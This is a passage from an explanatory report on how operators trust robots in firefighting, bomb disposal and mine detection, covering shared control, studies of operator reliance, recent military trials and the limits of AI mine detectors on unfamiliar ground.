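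It also gives no count of conflicts over control, such as an operator immediately reversing a switch the robot had made. The nearest evidence is a shared-control experiment by Acharya and colleagues, cited by Chiou and colleagues. People who believed most strongly that events depend on their own actions gave the robot the most commands, and a high percentage of those commands conflicted with what the robot was doing. The Birmingham design gives robot and operator equal authority, which leaves open who should prevail if they keep overruling each other.

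A less contentious arrangement is for the robot to recommend a switch and leave the decision to the operator. Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, include this option in their plans for a firefighting robot, which they are developing with the professional fire brigade in Graz, Austria. The trigger would be the robot's confidence in its current task, such as the estimated chance of a collision, and the robot would explain each change. This trigger could act before the robot got stuck, whereas the Birmingham rule acts only once progress is poor. However, a confidence trigger would miss any fault that did not lower the robot's confidence.

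### When reliability drops during a run

People's willingness to hand over control also depends on how the robot has performed so far. In *Effects of Changing Reliability on Trust of Robot Systems* (2012), Desai and colleagues varied a robot's reliability while operators chose between a fully autonomous mode and one in which it assisted their driving. According to Chiou and colleagues' summary, the effect of low reliability on trust became less apparent over time. People also took longer to return to autonomy after reliability recovered than they had taken to abandon it.

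The Beta model from the University of Michigan offers one explanation of why an early failure should cost more trust than a late one. In that model, trust is the share of good experience in a running tally, so a failure weighs more when the tally is short. Take the starting values used earlier (8 good, 2 bad), let each success add 1 and each failure add 2, and suppose that a robot fails at five of 25 tasks:

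| Trust | At the start | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks | After 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first five tasks fail | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| The last five tasks fail | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The early failures lower trust by 0.40 and the late ones by 0.23, but trust ends at the same level in both runs. A questionnaire given only at the end would therefore show no difference, even though the operator who saw the early failures distrusted the robot for most of the mission.

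The model assumes that the operator keeps watching the robot succeed. An operator who uses autonomy only when trust is at least 0.6 would have to see ten successes in a row after the early failures before using it again. But an operator who has gone back to the joystick sees no autonomous successes, so trust stays at 0.4 even if the robot now works perfectly. This may partly explain why people return to autonomy so slowly. A sensible remedy is to run the robot autonomously on a task where a mistake would do little harm, so the operator can see that it has recovered.

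An operator may be right to return slowly to autonomous control after a robot fails, because one good minute is weak evidence that it has recovered, particularly if nobody knows what went wrong. If the operator learns that dust had covered the scanner and a colleague has wiped it clean, they have reason to switch back sooner than the robot's recent record alone would suggest.

### Fort Carson: soldiers who drove by hand

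*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 US Army exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers in a modified armoured vehicle commanded uncrewed armed vehicles. The uncrewed vehicles could drive autonomously, but the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training.

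On a scale from 1 to 7, the soldiers who operated the robotic vehicles rated them 1.9 for safety, 1.6 for trustworthiness and 1.4 for autonomous capability. The gunners gave 3.7, 3.5 and 2.0. The gunners had not used the autonomous driving, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that they had picked up the operators' opinion of it. If so, one person's bad experience can reduce trust even among crew members who have not used the system.

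The crews still reached the qualifying score in 23 of 28 live-fire engagements, and the least experienced crew had four of the five failures. This does not show that they were right to drive by hand, because the scores measured how quickly they found and hit targets, and no crew repeated the course with the vehicle driving itself.

Brewer and colleagues attribute the reluctance to technical faults, to systems that did not make clear what had gone wrong, and to equipment that was new to the soldiers and still in development. They also point to the vehicles' speed limit in autonomous mode, which the designers had set partly for safety. Such a limit can defeat its purpose if crews respond by doing all the driving themselves. The Australian operators likewise switched to the joystick when the robots were too slow.

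Whether this was undertrust depends on how well the autonomous driving worked. If it was slow and often failed, low trust was justified and driving by hand was the right choice. But a crew that never uses the autonomous mode cannot notice when it improves, and may keep driving by hand after the faults are fixed.

### Robots in use in 2026

Autonomous driving has improved a great deal since then, as the war in Ukraine shows. In October 2026, a Ukrainian National Guard regiment sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv sector. The robot drove 93 percent of the way by itself and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). In late November, Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) described what appears to be the same run as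 almost 20 kilometres "with no one steering", which overstates the robot's autonomy.

Before the mission, a separate system travels the route and scans it with a laser to build a three-dimensional map. During the drive, the robot uses its cameras to detect the road, its edges and obstacles, and its software determines how to manoeuvre. The operator can change the route and set the speed for each section. The commander of the regiment's ground-robot battalion told Militarnyi that the operator becomes a dispatcher instead of a driver, and might eventually supervise several vehicles. The robot also depends less on a continuous radio or satellite link.

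A later interview with the commander shows how favourable the route was. According to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), the operator took over when the robot reached dense vegetation. On average, the AI can so far drive only 20 to 30 percent of typical routes by itself, because of rough ground and barriers. In the same account, autonomous driving gives the operator time to watch for drones, mines and ambushes. Ground robots on active parts of the front usually survive only three or four missions, so that time could matter more than slightly better driving.

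Longer missions have followed. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports an operation that the system's maker calls the first of its kind in the world. However, the length of a mission is a poor measure of autonomy without knowing how often a person had to take over.

The regiment plans to use its system next to evacuate people, which is closer to rescue work but still involves driving along a known route. Inside a collapsed building, nobody can scan the way in advance, and any earlier map is wrong. The Australian robots built their maps as they explored, so they are a better guide to what autonomy can do there. They needed the most help at narrow gaps, which are common in rubble.

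Fire services still seem to rely mainly on remote control. Frering and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most robots in the field were fully teleoperated and had limited skills, because automated skills fell far short of human performance and emergency crews did not accept full autonomy. Evidence from 2026 suggests gradual change at most. Firehouse lists *Firefighting Robots* (2026), on the Los Angeles City Fire Department, under remote-operated robots. The 2026 report *Lessons from the Field* found a wide gap between research robots and those that emergency services can buy.

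The Los Angeles department thinks its robots are most valuable for taking crews out of places they might not survive while still getting the fire under control. A robot driven by joystick from outside the building does this as well as an autonomous one, as long as the link holds and the driver has nothing more urgent to do. The case for autonomy is stronger when a fire service wants to send a robot beyond radio range, or to have one person run several robots and look at their pictures promptly.

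## Bomb disposal robots and their operators

Bomb disposal teams, like fire services, still mostly drive their robots by hand. If a robot fails, a technician may have to take over in person, so technicians' trust in the robot affects both how they use it and when they give up on it.

### The robot goes first

Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, describes how US military teams divide the work. A team usually has three to eight members, depending on the service and the mission. One member operates the robot, and others may never drive it. The team sends the robot to inspect the object first.

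Team leaders expect junior members to speak up, which is unusual in the military. Each technician knows some kinds of threat better than others, so a leader may defer to a colleague, but the leader makes the final decision. If the robot can't do the job, the leader may have to put on a protective suit and approach the threat. Before going, the leader explains the planned steps to the others, who then stay in contact from a distance.

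The leader who decides to stop using the robot is often the one who will take its place. This gives the leader a strong reason to let the robot try again, although every attempt keeps a road closed or troops waiting.

### What technicians thought of their robots

Carpenter interviewed 23 current and former bomb disposal personnel from the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. They relied on robots to look at and handle objects from a distance, and they agreed that a robot should take a person's place whenever possible. "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable," one said.

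They were much less confident that the robot would work. Several described radio links that failed for a few seconds and left the operator unsure which way the robot was facing. One had seen robots start spinning in circles for no apparent reason. Another had little confidence in a robot because its batteries died or it swerved into walls. A team leader said that robots had saved many lives, but that someone might have to walk out and recover one that was stuck or had lost its connection. Some also warned that a team that always used a robot would get too little practice working without one.

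Almost everyone called the robot a tool, yet many also described it as an extension of themselves or something like a team mascot. They named robots Elly, Fido and Danielle. One technician talked to the robot while working and washed it after missions. Another recalled feeling angry and "a little melancholy" when an explosion destroyed a robot, but also relieved that it was the robot and not the team.

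Carpenter concluded that danger to the robot did not affect the operators' decisions. The interviews support this for choices between losing a robot and risking a person. They are weaker evidence about smaller decisions, such as whether to wait a few more minutes before sending a favourite robot forward, because people may not notice or admit such a delay. When Carpenter asked one technician whether danger to the robot had ever affected a decision, he answered "yes and no". He said he would not miss a particular robot, but after four months he knew its quirks and would have to learn those of a new one. That would be a practical reason to protect a robot even for an operator who felt no affection for it.

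Kolb's 2012 web survey of 746 soldiers, which Carpenter cites, also did not show conclusively that working with robots in combat creates an emotional bond. A stronger test would compare how long operators hesitate when they do the same risky exercise with their own robot and with an unfamiliar one of the same model.

### A trust score for new equipment

Carpenter's participants had formed their opinions through use, but armed forces buying new equipment need technicians to judge it before they have used it. *Technology Trust* (2019), by Anderson and Mun of the Naval Postgraduate School, set out a plan to measure this early trust. The two joined a US Marine Corps project assessing commercially available bomb disposal systems.

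They defined trust in technology as a psychological state in which a person makes a prediction about using the technology, faces a risk in doing so and expects a good outcome. They used "risk" to mean the possibility of physical harm from misplaced trust. The definition is close to Lee and See's, but it excludes cases in which a failure would waste only time or money.

Their first interviews with technicians produced four themes. Technicians needed hands-on experience with equipment before they would trust it. The equipment's reputation within the team mattered as much as personal experience. They preferred simple equipment with only the features a mission required, and they rejected new systems in favour of older ones they already trusted. In a longer account of the project, also titled *Technology Trust*, Anderson and Mun (2021) add that the group was small and that some members had been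 badly injured when technology failed. The researchers acknowledge that those injuries may have made the group warier than other technicians.

Anderson and Mun also collected 86 trust-related terms from earlier research, including reliability, transparency, fear and popularity. They separated factors, which belong to the situation, from attributes, such as speed, which belong to the machine. The list was a starting point for experiments and did not show which items mattered most to technicians.

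The plan was to turn experienced users' knowledge into a score that could substitute for experience. Each system would get up to 100 points each for hardware, algorithms and links (its senses and connections). Marines would recognise the format because their physical fitness test also combines three scores into a total out of 300. Operational testing would inform a capability development document, which sets out what the Marine Corps requires of new equipment, so the technicians' experience could influence what the Corps bought.

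But a single total could mislead buyers. A robot that scored 80 in each category would total 240, and so would one that scored 100 for hardware, 100 for algorithms and 40 for links. The second robot might be excellent in an open field but useless deep inside a building. Technicians would need to see the three scores separately to know when to rely on it, which is Lee and See's point about functional specificity.

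Anderson (2021) reported the project's later results in a dissertation also called *Technology Trust*. The experiment varied how automated three systems were and how information about them was presented. Anderson concluded that people facing high risk could not develop trust in a technology without operational information about it, and that the level of automation was not a factor.

Technicians may still use a remote-controlled robot and an autonomous one differently. Anderson measured trust by asking people how useful and easy to use a system seemed and whether they intended to use it. These ratings can show whether information makes a system more acceptable, but not whether people then rely on it only when it works. Anderson and Mun recognised that a score based on inaccurate information would be a significant problem, but did not study it.

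### Why teleoperation lasted

Technicians' preference for simple, familiar equipment only partly explains why these robots stayed teleoperated. Mark Swinson of the US Army Research Office described the technical reason in *How to Trust Robots Further than We Can Throw Them*, a conference panel proposal by Bruemmer, Few and colleagues from about 2004. He argued that bomb disposal robots were hard to use well by remote control but not trustworthy enough to handle the task by themselves.

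Bomb disposal is difficult to automate because no two jobs are alike. Carpenter notes that people who make improvised devices change their methods more and more often, so software that has learned from past cases may not suit the next one. Mistakes can also be impossible to undo, and a robot that knocks over a suspicious object may not get a second attempt.

Manual control also kept the arms simple. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, explain that operators in the field move an arm joint by joint, using switches and joysticks, while they watch flat camera pictures. Operators can manage three or four joints this way, but an arm with seven, which can reach around obstacles more easily, is too complicated to control.

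Better displays can help operators even when the robot has no autonomy. Drascic and colleagues compared ordinary and stereoscopic screens in a teleoperated bomb disposal task, according to *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023). The stereoscopic screen, which gives a sense of depth, made highly repetitive work easier for both novices and experienced operators.

### Sharing control of the wheels and the arm

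For driving, shared control usually means that software adjusts the operator's steering. In the simplest version, the robot's direction is a weighted average:

direction = (1 − a) × operator's direction + a × software's direction

Shared control blends the operator's steering with the software's. If the operator steers straight ahead, the software calls for 20 degrees to the right to avoid a wall, and the two commands have equal weight, the robot turns 10 degrees to the right. The operator still chooses where to go but does not have to watch every corner. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) reports that combining joypad commands with automatic obstacle avoidance outperformed teleoperation in a simulated disaster task. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a design that predicts where the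 operator is heading and replans the route to match.

Software that avoids obstacles will normally steer a bomb disposal robot away from an object in its path, but the operator may need to bring the robot right up to that object. The software would then counteract the operator's steering at the most delicate moment of the approach. A sensible design would let the operator switch off obstacle avoidance for the last metre and show clearly that it was off.

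Some systems help operators control a robot's arm by offering suggestions. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues tested this with 12 experts. Six had expertise in bomb disposal, three of them professional technicians, and the other six had operated robots in a DARPA disaster-response competition. Without seeing the robot directly, the experts used its two arms to put a cylinder in a container, hold a box steady while removing a cylinder from it, and open a cabinet to press a button inside.

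Each person did every task with four kinds of control:

| Control | What the operator did |
|---|---|
| Direct, with camera pictures | Moved a small replica of the robot's arms, which the robot copied |
| Direct, with a 3D view added | The same, with a live 3D picture of the scene on the monitor |
| Planned by the operator | Placed virtual hands where the robot's hands should go, then checked and approved the robot's planned movement |
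| Suggested by the robot | Watched an animation of the robot's next proposed movement, then approved it or took over |

The experts took about as long with the robot's suggestions as with direct control, but with suggestions they bumped into the target object less often than with any other method and rated their workload lower. Operators were slowest when they placed the virtual hands themselves, particularly those in the bomb disposal group. When the robot made suggestions on the same screen, the two groups no longer differed significantly in speed. Adding the 3D view to direct control made people slower, perhaps because they had to adjust the view while moving the arms.

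The reduction in collisions compared with ordinary direct control was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the study made many comparisons. The reduction in workload is better supported. But the robot had learned these three tasks in advance from human demonstrations, and the objects stayed in the same places. A technician facing an unfamiliar object might have to reject most of the robot's suggestions, and would then save much less effort. The comparison also used two successful runs of each task, so it does not show how often each method would fail.

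### More autonomy as trust grows

Swinson proposed giving bomb disposal robots adjustable autonomy. A technician could begin with full teleoperation and hand over tasks as confidence grew, while keeping overall control. This would reduce the training and experience an operator needed at the start. Swinson's proposal is an early form of variable autonomy, which the Birmingham researchers later tested with driving.

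Bruemmer's group at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, also represented on the panel, found that shared control could improve performance, but that users who distrusted the robot sometimes ended up in a "fight" with it for control. Many other users readily gave up control even when the robot was performing badly and needed help. Bruemmer argued that understanding might matter more than trust, because people find ways to use a faulty robot they understand but often refuse to use a reliable one they don't understand.

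One of his methods was to have operators try to drive a heavy robot into a wall at high speed. The robot stopped two inches short every time, and they learned to trust it. This gave them good reason to rely on the robot to avoid walls, but no evidence that it could pick up an object without dropping it. Operators therefore have to build confidence in the robot separately for each task.

Trust in a robot also has to grow slowly if a failure would be serious. When a robot has succeeded n times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 30 perfect practice grasps, the robot might still fail one time in ten. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 perfect grasps, far more than most people would need to feel confident. The practice objects must also resemble the real ones.

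A team could reasonably accept a one-in-ten failure rate when a robot drives back from an inspection, because the operator can take over. For lifting a suspicious object, the team could require a much longer track record or still have a person approve each movement. Swinson's proposal would be safer if increases in the robot's autonomy depended on its tested reliability as well as the technician's confidence.

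### Trials and purchases in 2025 and 2026

Recent robots can reach more places than the ones Carpenter's participants used. ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (2025) reports that robots in a British trial in early 2025 opened doors, climbed stairs, and used sensors to classify and identify threats remotely. A robot dog also worked on devices during the trial. According to Forces News, bomb disposal experts at the site gave feedback to guide the next stage of investment.

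Armed forces are also still buying more conventional robots. The British defence ministry is getting 50 medium-sized T4 robots for army and navy teams under a £32 million project, according to DE&S's *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*. The T4 gives operators touch feedback, which should help them judge the robot's grip. *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions* (Fletcher, January 2026) reports a deal for 34 of the larger T7 robots.

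In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security described its assessment of a robot dog with cameras and an arm in El Paso, Texas. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) explains that responders can move the robot into an area remotely, observe conditions and collect information. The department also assessed mobile networks for places with unreliable radio coverage, which Carpenter's participants had complained about more than a decade earlier.

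The department presents this work as support for increasingly autonomous systems, but in the assessment it describes, people moved the robot and used what it found. ADS reports in *Dstl trials AI-powered drones for rapid explosives detection* (2026) that the British army has also tried drones that use AI to spot mines and other munitions, with disposal left to experts. The accounts of these trials and purchases do not state who finally decides whether an object is dangerous, but they are consistent with technicians still making that decision and deciding whether to send a person forward.

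### Three failures and their costs

A failed grasp usually delays the work by a few minutes, because the operator can try again. In the worst case, the device explodes and destroys the robot, but nobody gets hurt if the area is clear. The British T4 project works out at £640,000 per robot, although that figure may cover more than the machines. The team may also have no spare, and one of Carpenter's participants described losing a robot as a step closer to having to leave the truck himself.

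The harm from a lost connection depends on how long it lasts. A break of a few seconds disorients the operator, and the safest response is to stop and look around with the cameras. A permanent break may leave the robot beside the object, so that a technician has to go forward to recover it or finish the job. Even if nobody trusted the robot to handle the object on its own, the ability to retrace its route after losing contact would spare a technician the trip to recover it, provided it had put down whatever it was holding.

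Wrongly judging a device harmless is more dangerous than a failed grasp or a lost connection because it leads the team to drop its other protections. After either of those failures, the team still treats the object as dangerous, keeps people away and wears protective equipment. If the team believes the object is harmless, a technician may pick it up without a suit, and the public may return. The opposite error, treating a harmless bag as a bomb, wastes time and causes disruption.

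A team can use the C/L rule to decide how sure it should be before it ends an inspection. Suppose the team would keep a street closed for 1,000 hours to save one life, and one more hour of inspection would show whether the object is dangerous. That hour is worthwhile if the chance that the object would kill someone is above 1 in 1,000.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 suspicious objects are deadly, and that a robot's sensor detects 90 percent of those and never raises a false alarm. On average, it will report 95.5 of every 100 objects as harmless, including 0.5 that are deadly. An object reported as harmless therefore has about a 0.5 percent chance of being deadly, which is five times the threshold, so the inspection should continue. The sensor would have to miss fewer than about 2 percent of deadly objects before its report alone could justify stopping. These numbers are invented, but they show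 that a sensor can detect most deadly objects and still not be reliable enough to end an inspection.

How technicians would respond to such a report is unknown. Carpenter, Anderson and Mun, and Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues did not test advice about whether a device was dangerous, and there may be no published controlled study that has done so with bomb technicians. The suggested arm movements are the closest example, but the experts could watch an animation of each one and reject it if it looked wrong. A technician would need more evidence about the object to check a "harmless" verdict.

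A study is increasingly needed because armed forces are now trying out sensors that classify threats. It would have to give working technicians some wrong "harmless" reports and record whether they stopped inspecting too soon. It could usefully compare a classification alone with one that includes a tested probability, since the cadets in the building search caught most of a robot's errors when it reported its confidence.

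## Mine detection: missed mines and false alarms

A bomb technician inspects one object at a time, but a mine survey covers whole fields. Leaving a patch of ground unmarked in effect classifies it as harmless, and people may later walk, plough or build there. A detector's value therefore depends largely on how far people can trust that unmarked ground is safe.

### How software marks a possible mine

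Automated target recognition is software that looks for likely targets in sensor data, such as photographs from a drone or ground robot, or sonar images of the seabed. For the newer photographic systems, people train a neural network by drawing boxes around the mines in thousands of pictures. The network then draws boxes around anything that resembles a mine in a new picture and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. The operator sees only the boxes that score above a threshold.

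Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. In this example with invented numbers, a drone has photographed a field with 20 visible mines:

| Threshold | Mines marked | Mines missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 1 | 361 | 95% | 5% |

Recall is the share of the mines that the software marks, and precision is the share of its marks that are mines. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 finds six more mines but adds 22 false alarms, or about four per extra mine. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.1 finds three more mines but adds 337 false alarms, or 112 per extra mine. By the C/L rule, the second reduction is worthwhile if missing a mine does more harm than 112 needless checks.

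Designers usually set the detection threshold low to avoid missing a target, according to *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, 2020), so operators have to put up with many false alarms. Deminers using ordinary metal detectors already face up to 100 false alarms for every explosive item, according to *Land Release Research Agenda* (Rabie and Basto, 2026), written for the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). Adding ground-penetrating radar can cut this to about 40 in coarse, dry soil, but in worse soil there can still be 100 to 1,000.

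How much work and risk a false alarm creates depends on how people check it. An operator can dismiss a stone in a drone photograph at a glance, but a deminer usually has to dig up the source of a buried signal by hand. Most of the deaths that demining organisations reported to a shared accident database for 1977 to 2024 happened during this digging. Dogs and rats smell the explosive itself, which avoids false alarms from scrap metal, but Rabie and Basto consider most artificial sensors of this kind too immature for the field.

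### When the ground changes

A detector's recall on familiar ground is a poor guide to its recall elsewhere. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 detectors on pictures of two types of small mine lying on the ground in Italy. They then tested the detectors on other Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States. All 35 did worse on the American ground. These four show the range of results:

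| Detector | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 78.5% | 57.5% | 85.9% |
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 45.9% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 97.8% |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 70.2% | 18.4% | 54.0% |

YOLOv12-Small had the best overall accuracy in Italy. RF-DETR-Large, a slower detector, had the highest recall on American ground, at 67.5 percent. Lekhak and colleagues had set each detector's threshold to give the best balance of precision and recall on Italian pictures. A lower threshold would probably have found more of the American mines, but a survey team would need some mines in known positions on the new ground to know how far to lower it.

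Part of the failure in earlier tests came from a labelling mistake in the previous version of the image dataset, which swapped the names of the two mine types in the American images. Correcting this raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points, though a large gap between the two countries remained.

Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026), in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, found an even steeper drop. The PFM-1 is a plastic mine about 12 centimetres wide that armies scatter over wide areas. The researchers took more than 5,800 pictures of an inert one on gravel, grass, snow and other ground around a university campus, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*. They trained one detector on the mine alone and another on the mine plus a large public collection of everyday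 objects. For the final test, they photographed the inert mine and 3D-printed copies in new places and with new cameras. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, gives the results:

| | Precision, original test | Recall, original test | Precision, new pictures | Recall, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mine alone | 57% | 93% | 74% | 24% |
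| Trained on the mine and everyday objects | 94% | 85% | 80% | 14% |

On new pictures, the two detectors missed 76 and 86 percent of the mines. Yet an operator might have thought the first one had improved, because its precision (the share of its marks that were mines) rose from 57 to 74 percent. An operator who checks every mark finds every false alarm, but learns of a missed mine only if it turns up some other way. Operators can therefore place too much trust in a detector that marks very little and is usually right.

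The inert mine in the pictures used to train the detectors had a Cyrillic letter cut into it to show that it was a training device. The researchers suggest that the software may have learned to look for this letter, which live mines don't have.

Karwandyar told Binghamton University (2026) that the method is a "first-pass analysis" of whether a place may be hazardous. Low recall is less of a problem for that purpose, because scattered mines come in large numbers. If a field holds 20 visible mines and the detector has an independent 14 percent chance of marking each one, the chance that it marks at least one is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or 95 percent. But if tall grass hides most of the mines, the detector may miss them all. Even when it correctly shows that the field is mined, it gives almost no assurance about any particular spot.

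### What a "clear" is worth

Suppose that 40 of every 100 lanes through a suspect area contain a mine, and that the detector finds 90 percent of those and never raises a false alarm. It will report 64 lanes as clear, including four with a mine, so a clean scan leaves a risk of 4/64, or 6.25 percent. If the detector finds only 50 percent, it will report 80 lanes as clear, 20 of them wrongly, and the risk is 25 percent. A team that believes this detector finds 90 percent will underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

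In general, if p is the chance of a mine before the scan and d is the chance that the detector finds a mine that is there, the remaining risk is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Measured detection rates can go into the same formula. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) compares nine kinds of sensor on a test site with mines and other munitions in known positions. The table combines its results with those above, again starting from a 40 percent risk:

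| Sensor and target | Share found | Risk after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images, items on the surface | 94.8% | 3.4% |
| RF-DETR-Large software, surface mines on US ground | 67.5% | 17.8% |
| Radar on a cart, buried plastic items | 55.6% | 22.8% |
| Detector trained on the PFM-1 alone, new pictures | 24% | 33.6% |
| Radar on a drone, buried plastic items | 18.2% | 35.3% |
| Handheld metal detector, buried plastic items | under 10% | over 37.5% |

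These comparisons are rough because the software results count mines in individual pictures. A drone may photograph the same mine several times, which gives the software more chances to find it. But the table shows that a clean scan can be weak evidence that there are no mines when the sensor does not suit the mine type. Handheld metal detectors found over 95 percent of buried items containing iron at the same test site, so a team that did not know which mines to expect could not judge how reliable its own "clear" result was.

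A second scan helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If the misses are independent, scanning a lane again with the 90 percent detector lowers the risk from 6.25 percent to about 0.7 percent. But if the remaining mines are all plastic and the detector responds only to metal, the second scan does not lower the risk, and the team needs a different sensor.

A low risk after the scan is also weak evidence that the detector works. If only 2 percent of lanes in an area contain a mine and the detector misses half of those mines, about 99 percent of the lanes it reports as clear will still be free of mines. Its maker could truthfully advertise that figure, but a buyer needs to know what share of the mines the detector finds.

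The same calculation applies when a robot searches a building for survivors, finds no one, and the team crosses it off. If the chance that someone is inside is again 40 percent before the search, and the robot would find a survivor only half the time because of dust and rubble, a quarter of the buildings crossed off will have someone in them.

A rescue team should therefore lower a building's priority after a fruitless search instead of removing it from the list. Suppose the building next door is still unsearched and has a 15 percent chance of holding a survivor. With the 50 percent robot, a second search of the first building has a 12.5 percent chance of success, against 7.5 percent next door. Going back is the better choice unless whatever hid the survivor the first time would do so again. The team also needs to know where the robot went, because a fruitless search gives no evidence about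 rooms the robot did not enter. In the Australian mission in which the robots found only seven of 16 objects, they never explored part of the course.

### Advice from a machine and a colleague

Operators rarely rely on target recognition alone, so their opinion of it can affect how they treat other people's reports. In a 2023 experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, 50 psychology students looked for mines in 340 sonar images of the seabed. Each student gave a first answer, saw advice from an automated aid and a human "co-commander", and gave a final answer. A member of the research team played the co-commander, but a program generated the advice the students thought came from this person.

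The researchers gave half of the students an aid that raised many false alarms and the other half an aid that missed many mines:

| Share of all images | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Aid with many false alarms | 25% | 5.6% |
| Aid with few false alarms | 5.6% | 25% |
| Human adviser | 13.5% | 13.5% |

The two aids were wrong equally often, but their "no mine" reports were not equally reliable. If half of the images contained a mine (an assumed figure), the first aid's "no mine" reports would be wrong 18 percent of the time and the second aid's 36 percent.

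Trust in the aid fell as the students worked, but the kind of error it made had no significant effect on that trust (p = 0.47). The kind of error did seem to affect their opinions of the human adviser and themselves. Students whose aid missed more mines trusted the adviser more (p = 0.049), and their self-confidence rose during the experiment, while the other group's did not (p = 0.009 for the difference in pattern). The researchers suggest that these students noticed objects the aid had not marked and credited themselves and the adviser with finding them.

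The result for self-confidence is stronger than the result for trust in the adviser, because the trust comparison includes ratings from before the main task, and the change from those ratings onward did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.14). The students received no feedback during the task, so they could not know whether the unmarked objects were mines. Their growing confidence may have made them better at catching the aid's misses, or only more willing to ignore good advice. The published account covers only the questionnaires, so it is unclear which.

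The researchers had expected two advisers to make students rely more on themselves. When the aid and the adviser disagree about whether there is a mine, one of them must agree with the student's first impression, giving it a two-to-one majority. Going with the majority is sensible if all three are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, but not if one is much more accurate than the others or if a poor image misleads two of them in the same way.

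In another experiment, people trusted an automated system less over about 300 trials even though its reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent. When reliability started at 70 percent, trust rose as reliability improved.

### Breaching a minefield and clearing a field

To get across a minefield, army engineers breach it by opening a narrow lane, for example with armoured ploughs or explosive charges, often under enemy fire. Suppose a clean scan leaves a 6.25 percent chance of a mine in the lane, and a second scan would lower this to 0.7 percent, but waiting for it carries a 10 percent chance of losing a vehicle to enemy fire. If a mine would also destroy one vehicle, the commander should go at once, because the wait adds more risk than the second scan removes.

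Deminers on farmland are not under fire, so a second scan takes only more time and money. People will use the land for decades, and someone will probably step on a missed mine eventually. A detector that is good enough for breaching a minefield under fire may therefore be unacceptable for declaring a field safe, even if it performs equally well in both places.

The International Mine Action Standards reflect this difference. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* explains that they define clearance as removing or destroying all explosive ordnance in a specified area to a specified depth, or to other limits set by the national authority. A camera that cannot see below the surface cannot show that land has been cleared to the required depth.

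However, most suspected land may contain no mines, and clearing all of it would waste the time of scarce deminers. The standards therefore also allow authorities to release land after a survey, once the surveyors have made "all reasonable effort" to find evidence of explosives. Each national authority decides what counts as all reasonable effort. GICHD's *Technical Note 07.11/03* (2021) presents this concept as a way to use resources wisely while letting people use the land safely. Software that marks mines in pictures can help most at this stage, but a false "clear" could also do the most harm here, since no deminer will check the ground afterwards.

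### What counts as evidence

In January 2026, the standard on land release had its first major revision since 2008. The UN Mine Action Service report *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026) describes two changes that affect robots and drones. Remote sensing can now serve the purpose of a technical survey, which formerly meant investigating the ground itself, if the equipment has gone through proper trials. Authorities now base release on whether the evidence meets national criteria, regardless of which activity produced it.

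James Cowan, who heads the demining charity HALO Trust, told the meeting that the new standard permits cancelling land that does not need clearing. HALO's workforce had shrunk from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months, and Cowan sees better technology as the way to do more with fewer people. But the Libyan Mine Action Centre raised concerns about how to bring AI into national standards and remain accountable to communities. A Libyan demining organisation that first tried drones in 2016 also said it was still unclear whether a drone survey is enough on its own.

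The revised standard requires trials, but there is no generally accepted way to carry them out. Rabie and Basto report that this makes it hard for national authorities to authorise remote sensing. They also report that metal detectors are the only detection system with their own test protocol in the standards, and that this protocol dates from 2003. They expect AI to speed up the search through drone pictures, but warn that it needs large sets of training pictures, including some of partly hidden items. They say the field has yet to establish AI methods for satellite images that people can trust.

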